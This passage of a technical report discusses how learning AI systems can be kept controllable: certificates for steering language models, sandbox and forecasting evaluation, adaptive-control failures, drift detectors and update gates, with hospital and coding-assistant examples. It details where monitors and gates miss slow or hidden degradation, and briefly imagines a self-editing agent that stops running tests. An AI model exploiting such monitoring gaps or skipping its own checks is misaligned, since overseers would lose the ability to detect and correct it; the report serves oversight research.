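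Estimating a controllable set takes many more dialogues, because the tester must repeat the procedure for many openings and get all the estimates right. Cheng and colleagues ask for 90 per cent of openings, a 5 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence. If the tester splits the remaining 5 per cent risk evenly between the two stages, their formulas give 64 openings with 198 dialogues each, or about 12,700 in total. An automated pipeline could run that many for each new version of the coding assistant, but they would cover only one measured quantity.

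### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested three open language models from 2025, each with three to four billion weights. In the formality task, they asked a model for a story with a given level of formality. After each miss, an automatic reply gave the model its score and the requested score. With no worked examples in the first prompt, none of the models was fully controllable within five turns. They did better with five worked examples, and the table shows how much of each requested range was then controllable.

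| Quantity requested | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, from 0 to 1 | Not all | All | All |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An odd or an even number | Not all | All | Not all |
| Length of text, 1 to 10 characters | Less than 80% | Less than 80% | 80% |

A model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on another. Gemma3-4B did best on word length but was not fully controllable when asked for an odd or an even number. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it also failed that task because its success depended on how the conversation had opened, which average accuracy alone would not have shown.

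Feedback did not reliably bring the models closer to the target. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write text that was 96.31 per cent formal. Its replies scored between 99.62 and 99.72 per cent, and by the last turn it was repeating an earlier sentence.

A model may also be able to produce every value without reliably producing the one requested. Two image generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, produced every level of colour saturation during the tests, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. They count as controllable because some prompt led to each level, but a user who wanted 30 per cent saturation would have had to find that prompt by luck. FLUX-s was better at producing a requested number of objects between 0 and 20. The correlation was above 0.9, though its typical error was still about 3.5 objects. A useful pass mark would therefore cover both how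 much of the range a model can reach and how closely its results match the requests.

Larger models generally did better. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the controllable share of the formality range grew with size. The largest still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Today's leading models are far more capable than these, so the figures are weak evidence about them, but the same method would work on them.

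The failures are also weaker evidence of uncontrollability than they may seem. Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompts produce each extreme of formality, so a gap in a measured set means that the sampled prompts did not produce those values. Their estimate also keeps only the values reached from every sampled opening, which is stricter than the 90 per cent definition. With 64 sampled openings, the estimate would keep a value reachable from 95 per cent of openings only about 4 per cent of the time.

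### Why a certificate covers only one version

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) places this kind of test in a wider framework. It describes a generative model as four nested loops: combining information across the pieces of a text, passing the result through the model's layers, building up a reply step by step, and exchanging replies with the outside world. Each loop has its own state and could have its own controller. Prompts act only on the outermost loop, where the controller has access to the model's output but not to what happens inside the model.

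A controller can also act between a model's layers. It uses a linear formula, fitted in advance, to estimate a feature such as negative sentiment from the model's internal activity. If the estimate leaves a permitted range, the controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe experiments in which this made a language model's text less negative without making it less natural, and slowed down a simulated robot without lowering its success rate.

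The weights stay fixed in all four loops. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat training as a separate, slower loop that runs before release. Engineers have well-developed methods for nested loops, but they require the outer loop to change so slowly that it is effectively constant for the inner ones. Nobody has yet used these methods to combine the four controllers. The coding assistant's weights change every five hours, which is still slow compared with the time it takes to write a reply. The self-editing agent can rewrite its memory between two steps of the same task, so it lacks this separation of timescales. Retraining may also invalidate the fitted formula for sentiment, because the same internal activity may no longer correspond to the same sentiment.

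Cheng and colleagues say their guarantees "do not transfer" to a different choice of prompts, openings or measuring function. The model is also part of the system's definition, so a version with new weights is a new system without a certificate. The number of dialogues needed for a certificate is the same for every distribution of prompts, but the certified set depends on which prompts the tester sampled. Amo Alonso and Pavone's claim that such certificates hold independently of any particular distribution is therefore too strong.

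An old certificate could still hold after a small update if somebody could limit how much the update changes behaviour. Suppose each update changes the probability of any outcome by at most two percentage points. A bin that the first version hit 5 per cent of the time might fall to 3 per cent, then to 1 per cent, and after the third update the guarantee would no longer hold. The coding assistant would reach that point in 15 hours, and its training does not ensure even the two-point limit.

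### Steering a system that other people also teach

A system that learns from use receives inputs from its users and surroundings as well as from its controller, the only source considered so far. The controller wants the reachable set to be large under its own inputs and small and predictable under all others.

A model whose state is a single number *z* shows what this depends on. The next state is *z*′ = *az* + input, where the controller can add or subtract up to 1 at each step and users can add or subtract up to 0.1. Setting *a* = 0.9 favours the controller, because users can never push *z* further than 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 from zero, while the controller can push it almost to 10.

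If *a* = 1.1, a steady push of 0.1 from the users takes *z* to 1.1ⁿ − 1 after *n* steps. The controller can push back with at most −1, which leaves a net push of −0.9 while the users keep pushing. That can lower *z* only while *z* is below 9, because above that it grows by more than 0.9 a step on its own. After 24 steps *z* is about 8.8, and the controller can still slowly bring it back. After 25 steps it is about 9.8, and the controller no longer can. A test at release would show that the controller could easily move *z* up or down, but not that it must start pushing back by step 24.

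The value of *a* also determines how predictable the system is. If two copies receive the same inputs but start slightly apart, the difference between them is multiplied by *a* at every step. After 50 steps, it has shrunk to 0.5 per cent of its original size if *a* = 0.9, and grown 117-fold if *a* = 1.1. Update rules that shrink such differences are called contractive. They make the system easier to predict, but they also shrink the effect of the controller's corrections. With *a* = 0.9, only 0.5 per cent of a correction is left after 50 steps unless the controller repeats it.

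No single number describes a real system, which may be contractive in some respects and not in others. But a company could turn the two reachable sets into a test. It might require that, from at least 90 per cent of the states its coding assistant has been in over the past year, engineers can bring the rate of insecure code to any chosen level between 0.5 and 2 per cent within ten versions. It might also require that simulated users cannot move that rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point over the same ten versions. (Whether a feed's viewers can steer what they see is a matter for a later section.)

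### Evaluating trajectories

To run such a test, the company has to observe how its assistant behaves after many rounds of learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should generally examine how a learning system's behaviour changes over time, and they propose two tools for doing so.

Evaluators can use a sandbox, an isolated environment where they give copies of the system long simulated histories across many sessions. They can script the inputs, including attacks, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they test the system's capabilities and tendencies, with learning switched off so that the system doesn't learn from the tests. The results show which kinds of behaviour the system reaches and how often.

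The sandbox records also provide training data for the other tool, a forecasting monitor. It uses the system's current state and expected inputs to predict how the system will behave some steps later, and it estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues already does something similar on a small scale, predicting how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a conversation. In the example with *a* = 1.1, a monitor that detected the trend at step 10 would leave the controller 14 steps to act.

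Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that both tools could fail. Forecasting is difficult if the system has sensitive dependence, where tiny differences in its state or inputs grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. With *a* = 1.1, an error of 0.001 in measuring the state grows to 1 in about 73 steps. Measuring ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 24 steps. Adding randomness to the updates does not remove the problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues think sensitive dependence is plausible for learning in context, in stored memory and in weights, but they argue this from mathematics and do not measure it in any of these cases.

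The sandbox can mislead if the system has several attractors, states or patterns that it settles into from different starting points. Under the rule *z*′ = 1.5*z* − 0.5*z*³, a system that starts slightly above 0 settles at 1, and one that starts slightly below 0 settles at −1. If every test run started slightly above 0, the testers would never see the system settle at −1. Similarly, if the self-editing agent notes in its first week that running tests wastes time, it may stop running them, gather no evidence that they help, and keep the note. Another copy with a luckier first week might become a careful tester.

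Evaluators would need about 30,000 sandbox histories without a bad outcome to be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary histories ends in one. That would not cover attackers, who choose their inputs to find the exceptions. One pair of diverging copies can demonstrate sensitive dependence, and one run can reveal a new attractor, but no number of runs can prove that either is absent.

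This limits Pacchiardi and colleagues' reply to the objection that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid these problems. They reply that the question is empirical and that evaluators should start collecting evidence on today's systems, but sandbox evidence could only show that a particular system has the problems, not that it lacks them. A proof that the update rule is contractive would be more reassuring, and contractive rules are among the designs they recommend. They also suggest preventing a system from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

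Other critics might say that existing methods are good enough. Output filters can block harmful text whatever the system has learned, and developers already attack their models and retrain test copies before release to see what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that filters may miss new abilities or catch them too late, and that pre-release tests don't account for what a deployed system has actually experienced. The second point is a good argument for forecasting monitors, but a sandbox filled with attacks and simulated users is close to a longer version of what developers do now.

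Systems with well-defined tasks can still be fully tested after every update, although Pacchiardi and colleagues rule this out for general-purpose systems. The hospital does not need trajectory evaluation, because its staff can retest all of the model's functions every month. The case for trajectory evaluation is strongest for the self-editing agent, because it can change at any time and does open-ended work.

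### Controllers that retune themselves

Engineers have been building adaptive controllers since the 1950s. These controllers change their own settings while running, usually because the machine they control behaves differently in different conditions. An important setting is the gain, which determines how strongly the controller reacts to an error. An aircraft responds sluggishly if the gain is low and oscillates if the gain is too high.

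The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The MH-96 measured oscillations at around half a cycle per second. It lowered its gains when the oscillations exceeded a threshold and otherwise raised them, which kept the gains as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed gains.

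On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls as the aircraft passed 85,000 feet. It drifted off its heading, reached its peak altitude of 266,000 feet and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin into a dive, but the MH-96 then began a sustained oscillation that prevented him from recovering further. The aircraft broke up and Adams was killed.

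Dydek and colleagues reproduced much of this in a simulation by suddenly removing 80 per cent of one control surface's effectiveness. The fault changed the aircraft so much that no gain the MH-96 chose was adequate. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault, and they conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have been safe. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a simulation that did not reproduce the whole accident, and the modern controller's equations explicitly allow for a loss of control effectiveness. The self-tuning controller was also only part of the cause. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also give weight to electrical and instrument failures, which affected the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in the design of the cockpit interface.

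The accident showed the need for guarantees, and by the end of the 1970s theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) examined what these proofs assumed. The designer had to know the controlled machine's "relative degree", which describes how directly it responds to an input, and an upper limit on its complexity. For controllers that work in discrete steps, the designer had to know the exact delay before an input takes effect. The inputs also had to vary enough for the controller's settings to converge on their correct values.

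Real machines have fast vibrations or delays that the designer's model leaves out, and they are always subject to outside disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues showed that together these can make an adaptive controller unstable. In the simplest version, the controller changes its gain at a rate equal to the error multiplied by another signal in the system. Suppose a disturbance makes the error oscillate as 0.1 sin ω*t* and the other signal as sin ω*t*. Their product is 0.1 sin² ω*t*, which is never negative and averages 0.05. The gain therefore rises by about 0.05 a second, or 30 in ten minutes, even though the error never exceeds 0.1. Eventually the gain is high enough to excite the vibrations that the model left out, and the machine can become unstable.

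A persistent disturbance of any frequency could start this process, including a constant one or the hum of the mains supply. Part of the argument was informal, and Rohrs and colleagues supported it with simulations. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. Slowing the adaptation does not fully solve the problem, since Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe an instability that affects slow adaptation.

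Later designs dealt with many of these problems, often by keeping the settings within fixed limits. *Robust Sampled-Data Adaptive Control of the Rohrs Counterexamples* presents a controller that stabilises the same systems that Rohrs and colleagues had used. Guarantees still depend on conditions. For example, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, prove that their flight controller's response stays within bounds if the commands change slowly enough.

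The coding assistant's update rule is far more complicated than these, but it also accumulates small corrections from an imperfect signal. If users are slightly more likely to accept code that looks confident, that bias pushes in the same direction at every update, so it does not average out. The early proofs also required the delay between an update and its effects to be known, and the company does not know it. The company finds out within seconds whether a user has accepted a suggestion, but it may take three months for someone to discover that the code has a security hole. By then the company will have released more than 400 further versions.

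## Controllable as monitored: detecting that behaviour has changed

The coding assistant's makers cannot correct a fault they have not noticed. A system can therefore also be called "controllable" if its operator keeps measuring it while it is in use and finds out when its behaviour changes. To meet this standard, the operator must detect a specified change within a specified time, without too many false alarms.

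### Changes in the world and changes in the model

A model that predicts an outcome *Y* from inputs *X* can become inaccurate because the world has changed. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes three kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(*X*). If a hospital opens a ward for older patients, more of its model's inputs will come from them, but the risk for any given patient stays the same. Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(*Y*). In winter more patients have influenza, though it causes the same symptoms. Concept drift is a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, P(*Y* | *X*), as when a new treatment makes the same blood results less dangerous.

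In practice, different kinds of change often happen together. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out that an epidemic can make a disease more common while mutations alter its symptoms.

A system that keeps learning can change even when the world does not, so a fall in accuracy may come from a change in either the model or the world. An operator can test for each by holding the other fixed. The model has changed if its outputs on a saved set of inputs differ from those it gave before. To test for a change in the world, the operator can check whether a saved copy of the release version does worse on this month's patients than on last year's.

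### Language models that change without notice

Companies that rent access to a language model often cannot see when the provider changes it. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted over several months. Customers can check for such changes by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the responses, even if they don't know the right answers.

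*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a large trial of this approach. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested the probabilities of a single token from 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model). They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect a fixed version. Two providers would not give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

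Many providers do not reveal token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets round this with "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost tied. If their probabilities are 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order and so change the model's visible answers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and has been run on 131 endpoints.

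This sensitivity is useful for catching changes to a system that is supposed to be frozen. It is much less useful for the coding assistant, because the alarm would go off with every release. The company already knows that the weights have changed and needs to know whether the assistant has got worse.

### How the main detectors work

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares two distributions. The operator sorts cases into groups, such as bands of predicted risk, and records the share *q* in each group at release and the share *p* now. The index adds up one term for each group:

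PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds for the population stability index. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. Suppose the hospital model put 70 per cent of patients in the low-risk band at release, 20 per cent in the middle band and 10 per cent in the high-risk band, and the shares are now 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The three terms are 0.067, 0.041 and 0.069, and their sum is 0.18. This counts as a small change by convention, even though the share of high-risk patients has doubled.

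The thresholds also ignore sample size. With ten groups and 100 new patients, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. The index doesn't use outcome data, so it can't detect when patients look the same as before but fare differently.

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test looks for small changes that persist. To watch for a rise in the error rate from 10 to 12 per cent, the operator keeps a running score *S*, sets *e* to 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and updates the score after each case:

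*S*′ = max(0, *S* + *e* − 0.11)

At an error rate of 10 per cent, the sum falls by 0.01 per case on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 12 per cent, it rises by 0.01 per case on average until it crosses a threshold and triggers an alarm. With a threshold of 10, the alarm comes after roughly 600 cases on average, but false alarms occur about every 3,000 cases. A threshold of 20 makes false alarms about ten times rarer and raises the average delay to roughly 1,500 cases. The Page–Hinkley test is similar, but it compares each result with the average of all results so far instead of a rate fixed in advance.

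With either test, the operator has to decide how large a change to look for. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that doesn't require the operator to guess how fast change will come. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and, after each new one, tries splitting the window in two at different points. If the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than a calculated limit, it reports a change and discards the older part. While results are stable, the window grows, so ADWIN can detect smaller differences. The paper proves limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

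Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to ignore harmless shifts. The operator chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points of extra error. At release, the operator tests the model on a held-out sample to get an upper limit for its original error rate. After each new labelled case, the operator calculates a lower limit for the current error rate. The alarm goes off only when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

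The lower limits come from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold together with a chosen probability. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below, say, 5 per cent, however often the operator looks. By contrast, an ordinary test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, repeated on fresh data every month, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

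To test the method, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained an image classifier on clean handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. Blurring the digits or adding zigzag lines was visible but did not consistently harm the classifier's performance. Moving the digits within the image was arguably the least noticeable change, but it reduced performance the most. An alarm for any change in the inputs would not have distinguished between these distortions.

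This reliability makes the method slow. In one simulation, a release sample of 1,000 cases put the upper limit about 2.5 points above the measured error. With a measured error of 10 per cent and a five-point tolerance, the lower limit would have to pass 17.5 per cent to trigger an alarm. When the data can drift, the method also tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If error jumps from 10 to 20 per cent after 10,000 cases, the overall average takes another 2,500 cases to reach even 12 per cent. Starting a new test at every case solves that problem, but the method then guarantees only a minimum average time between false alarms.

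### How many cases detection takes

Even a simple test needs a lot of data. Suppose the operator knows that the error rate was 10 per cent, tests once, accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a rise to 12 per cent. The number of labelled cases required is

*n* = [(1.645 √(0.10 × 0.90) + 0.842 √(0.12 × 0.88)) / 0.02]² ≈ 1,470

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of the change, large changes take far fewer cases to detect. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes only about 70 cases.

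The time needed to collect 1,470 cases depends on what counts as a case. If the hospital cares about the share of deteriorating patients its model misses, only patients who deteriorate count. Figures for sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, give a rough idea of how many such patients there are. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis cases and dates for four American health systems, and the waiting times can be calculated from these.

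| Health system | Sepsis cases per week | Weeks to reach 1,470 |
|---|---|---|
| Emory (six hospitals) | 216 | 7 |
| University of Michigan | 78 | 19 |
| MetroHealth | 34 | 44 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 31 | 48 |

At every system except Emory, staff who refit a model monthly would replace it at least four times before they had enough cases to test the first version. With a month's cases at Michigan, about 340, they could detect only a rise to 14 per cent or more. Counting errors across all patients there would take less than a week, but that error rate mostly reflects the many patients who were never going to deteriorate.

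The coding assistant provides plenty of cases, but labelling them takes a lot of reviewers' time. To check 1,470 suggestions in the five hours before the next version arrives, the company would need to complete 294 security reviews an hour. At ten minutes each, that would occupy 49 reviewers.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented example of monitoring in practice, or of its absence, is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version, which calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) applied that version to the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

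The model's AUC was 0.63, meaning it had a 63 per cent chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. At the study's alert threshold, the model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated them from when a clinician acted, so its model partly learned to predict what clinicians already knew. The gap is therefore not evidence of drift. A drift detector started at Michigan on the first day would have used the poor performance as its baseline and might never have raised an alarm.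 Detecting change is useful only if someone has checked the model's initial performance locally.

The same model behaved differently when COVID-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The number of alerts rose by 43 per cent, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. The study did not measure accuracy. Some of the increase was probably justified, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

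Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient. The population stability index (PSI), calculated on the share of patients with alerts across the 24 hospitals, is about 0.10, which barely counts as a "small change". In this case the staff detected the change better than the customary threshold would have.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can fit to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters while the first version ran silently. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still produced many false alarms. The score at which it caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold chosen at one hospital could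 fail badly at another.

### Slow drift in hospitals

Some hospital models get worse too gradually for ward staff to notice. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reviews two long-term studies of calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks. In one, researchers built models to predict acute kidney injury using data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then tested them on patients up to 2012. The models ranked patients by risk about as well as before, with an AUC of around 0.75, but increasingly overestimated that risk.

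The predictions of EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of death after heart surgery, moved far from actual death rates. In 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 per cent while the average prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.6 per cent. By the end, the model predicted almost three deaths for each one that occurred. A hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients by risk could miss this error.

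Monitoring remains patchy. A review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reports that 58.1 per cent of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those did not check for drift continuously. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. (A later section covers what regulators require.)

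### When labels arrive late or not at all

CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, ADWIN, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method all normally require labels that show which predictions were right. The hospital learns within a day whether a patient has deteriorated, but a model that predicts readmission within 30 days can't be scored for a month. This delay adds to the time needed to collect enough cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee still holds when labels arrive in late batches, but the alarm comes correspondingly later.

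Automation can remove the labels altogether. If software clears normal chest X-rays without a radiologist looking at them, nobody provides the second opinions that used to expose mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists re-read a random selection. The coding assistant's makers could likewise have experts review a random sample of accepted suggestions. Users' complaints would provide labels mainly for the faults that users can see.

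### When a useful model looks wrong

In medicine, a correct warning can prevent the event it predicted. Suppose the hospital model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 30 of the flagged patients and 20 of the others would deteriorate, so the model catches 60 per cent of cases and 30 per cent of its alerts are right. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of the 30 deteriorations. In the records, only 15 per cent of alerts now appear right, and the model appears to have caught 15 of 35 cases, or 43 per cent. Both figures fell because the alerts led to effective treatment, so an alarm would wrongly signal a fault in a model that has not changed.

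Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the measured share of cases caught was off by about 40 per cent of its true value, and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65 per cent. They warn that hospitals could respond by altering or abandoning effective models. The share of unflagged patients who stay well remains a reliable measure if doctors respond only to alerts. In the example, it is 880 out of 900 in either case.

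Ansari and colleagues also derive a correction. The true share of correct alerts equals the observed share plus the fraction of flagged patients whom the model saved. Here the model flagged 10% of all patients and saved 1.5%, so the correction gives 0.15 + 0.015/0.10 = 0.30, the right answer. In practice nobody knows who was saved, so the hospital has to estimate that fraction from the treatment's effect and the number of additional patients treated. This requires measuring every factor that influences both treatment and outcome, and the hospital can't tell from the data whether it has done so.

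A hospital could instead monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, prove that this can work if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk. The proof also requires either that nothing else linked to the outcome affects who gets treated, or that any resulting bias stays constant. They also simulate doctors who trust the model so much that they treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent. Few untreated high-risk patients were left to monitor, so the alarm came much later when the change mainly affected that group.

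The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis partly because doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. They acknowledge that an alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. But an operator cannot assume that treatment always biases the figures in the same direction.

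### When the baseline moves

All these difficulties apply to frozen models too, but learning adds another because each update changes the model that the operator is measuring. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* observes that if a model changes with every new data point, only the next data point is available for validating each version. It proposes scoring every prediction before the model learns from the outcome, and tracking the scores over time. This evaluates the sequence of versions as a whole but doesn't establish that the current one is sound.

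In simulations by Feng and colleagues, retraining delayed the alarm after a large change by a median of 80 cases. After a smaller change, the alarm went off less than half the time, often because retraining had repaired the model before the monitor had enough evidence of a problem. Feng and colleagues also stress that monitoring and training must use separate cases, which leaves fewer for each.

They then tested the method on 2,434 past surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. With a frozen model, the alarm went off in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May. With a model retrained every ten patients, there was no alarm. But collecting the retrained model's baseline took until October 2020, so it already included months of the pandemic. The monitor also tracked only calibration. The retrained model gave fairly accurate average risks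 but was poor at telling apart patients who would and wouldn't have nausea (its AUC was 0.63).

Slow change is the hardest to catch. Suppose 1 per cent of the coding assistant's suggestions are insecure at release, and each new version adds 0.01 percentage points. After a year of updates every five hours, the rate would be above 18 per cent. Comparing each version with the one before it would take about 12 million labelled suggestions per version to notice the difference. Comparing version 100 with the release version would take about 1,800 from each, because by then the rate has doubled. Page–Hinkley's running average moves with slow drift, and ADWIN deletes its older data after each alarm, so neither preserves the release version as a standard. (The next section deals with the related problem of approving a long series of small updates.)

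### Reference versions and held-out groups

Running a saved copy of the release version on the same cases as the current version can help show why performance has fallen. If both get worse, the world has probably changed, but if only the current version does, the likely cause is learning. Epic's first version provided such a comparison by running silently behind the second, which required few extra resources and did not affect care.

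Silent running has limits. Doctors act on the current version's alerts, so treatment distorts the outcomes used to judge both versions, especially for patients the current version flags. A silent copy of the self-editing agent can propose actions but never receives their results, so the comparison is no longer valid once the copy proposes a different action from the live agent.

The hospital could avoid these problems by withholding the model's output from a randomly chosen group of patients and measuring the model's accuracy on that group alone. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the choice as between observational data, which ordinary care produces, and interventional data, which requires changing what happens to patients.

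The ethical problem with withholding alerts is that some patients lose a warning that might have helped them. Ansari and colleagues call the arrangement a perpetual or recurring randomised trial, and note that it becomes harder to defend once the model is part of standard care. It is also slow. If Michigan withheld alerts from 5 per cent of patients, it would see about four sepsis cases a week among them and need seven years to reach 1,470 cases. If alerts would have prevented serious harm in one case out of 20, about 73 of these patients would have suffered serious harm because their alerts were withheld.

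Withholding alerts is easiest to justify at the beginning, when nobody knows whether the model helps. Later, the hospital could withhold them only for borderline patients, whose benefit from an alert is most doubtful, but then it would learn little about the high-risk patients who matter most. The decision is easier for the video company, because showing 1 per cent of viewers last year's ranking does them little harm and lets the company see both what the feed has learned and how it affects people.

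### Alarms and the power to act

Detecting a change helps only if somebody can respond to it. At Michigan, the nurses noticed the extra alerts, and the hospital had the authority and the means to switch them off. A customer who detects that a rented language model has changed can switch to another provider but can't restore the old version. The customer controls whether to use the model, but not the model itself.

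Organisations that can replace a model do not always do so, even after published evidence that it performs poorly. According to Epic's figures for August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of its model four years after the study of it. Some may have had good reason to keep it, since that version reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study.

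Monitoring therefore meets at most the first of the two conditions in TS 8200, that a system show its state to the controller. It contributes to control only if the controller can detect a change and respond before the harm becomes serious or irreversible. In the earlier example, where the controller had to start pushing back by step 24, a monitor with a typical delay of 30 steps would leave the system uncontrollable.

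For the hospital, a combined definition might require staff to notice within six weeks, in at least 80 per cent of trials, when the share of deteriorating patients that the model misses rises from 10 to 20 per cent. It might also allow no more than one false alarm a year and require staff to be able to return to an earlier version within a day. Staff could run the trials on old records with artificial faults added. A hospital with 30 relevant cases a week might well meet this definition but could still take most of a year to notice a rise from 10 to 12 per cent.

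## Controllable as tested: approving each update before it takes effect

A gate is a test that an update must pass before it takes effect, whereas a monitor raises an alarm only after a worse version is in use. A system is controllable in this sense if every update has to go through the gate and bad ones rarely pass. The hospital, for example, would keep using its current risk model until the refitted one had passed.

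To set up a gate, the hospital has to choose a measure of performance, a reference version, a margin and a confidence level. Suppose it uses the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, and will accept a loss of at most *m*. It runs both versions on the same test patients and calculates *d*, the new version's AUC minus the reference's, along with the standard error SE, which measures how far chance typically moves *d*. At 95 per cent confidence, the update passes if

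*d* − 1.645 × SE > −*m*

With *m* = 0.01, a new version that scores 0.002 lower passes if SE is 0.004, because −0.002 − 0.0066 = −0.0086, which is above −0.01. It fails if SE is 0.008, so the old version stays in place when there is too little data. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and drug companies use it to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one.

### Why a series of sound tests can fail

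This gate has a 5 per cent chance of approving an update that is just bad enough to deserve rejection. If the hospital tests 24 such updates over two years, each on new patients, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 per cent. This is the worst case, because the chance of a wrong approval is lower if some of the updates are good or are much worse and so less likely to pass.

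Losses can also build up even when every test gives the right answer. If each update is compared with the last approved version and is allowed to be up to 0.01 worse, twenty approvals can lower the AUC from 0.80 to 0.60, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. More test data won't prevent this, because a very precise test would reliably approve an update that is 0.009 worse. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep.

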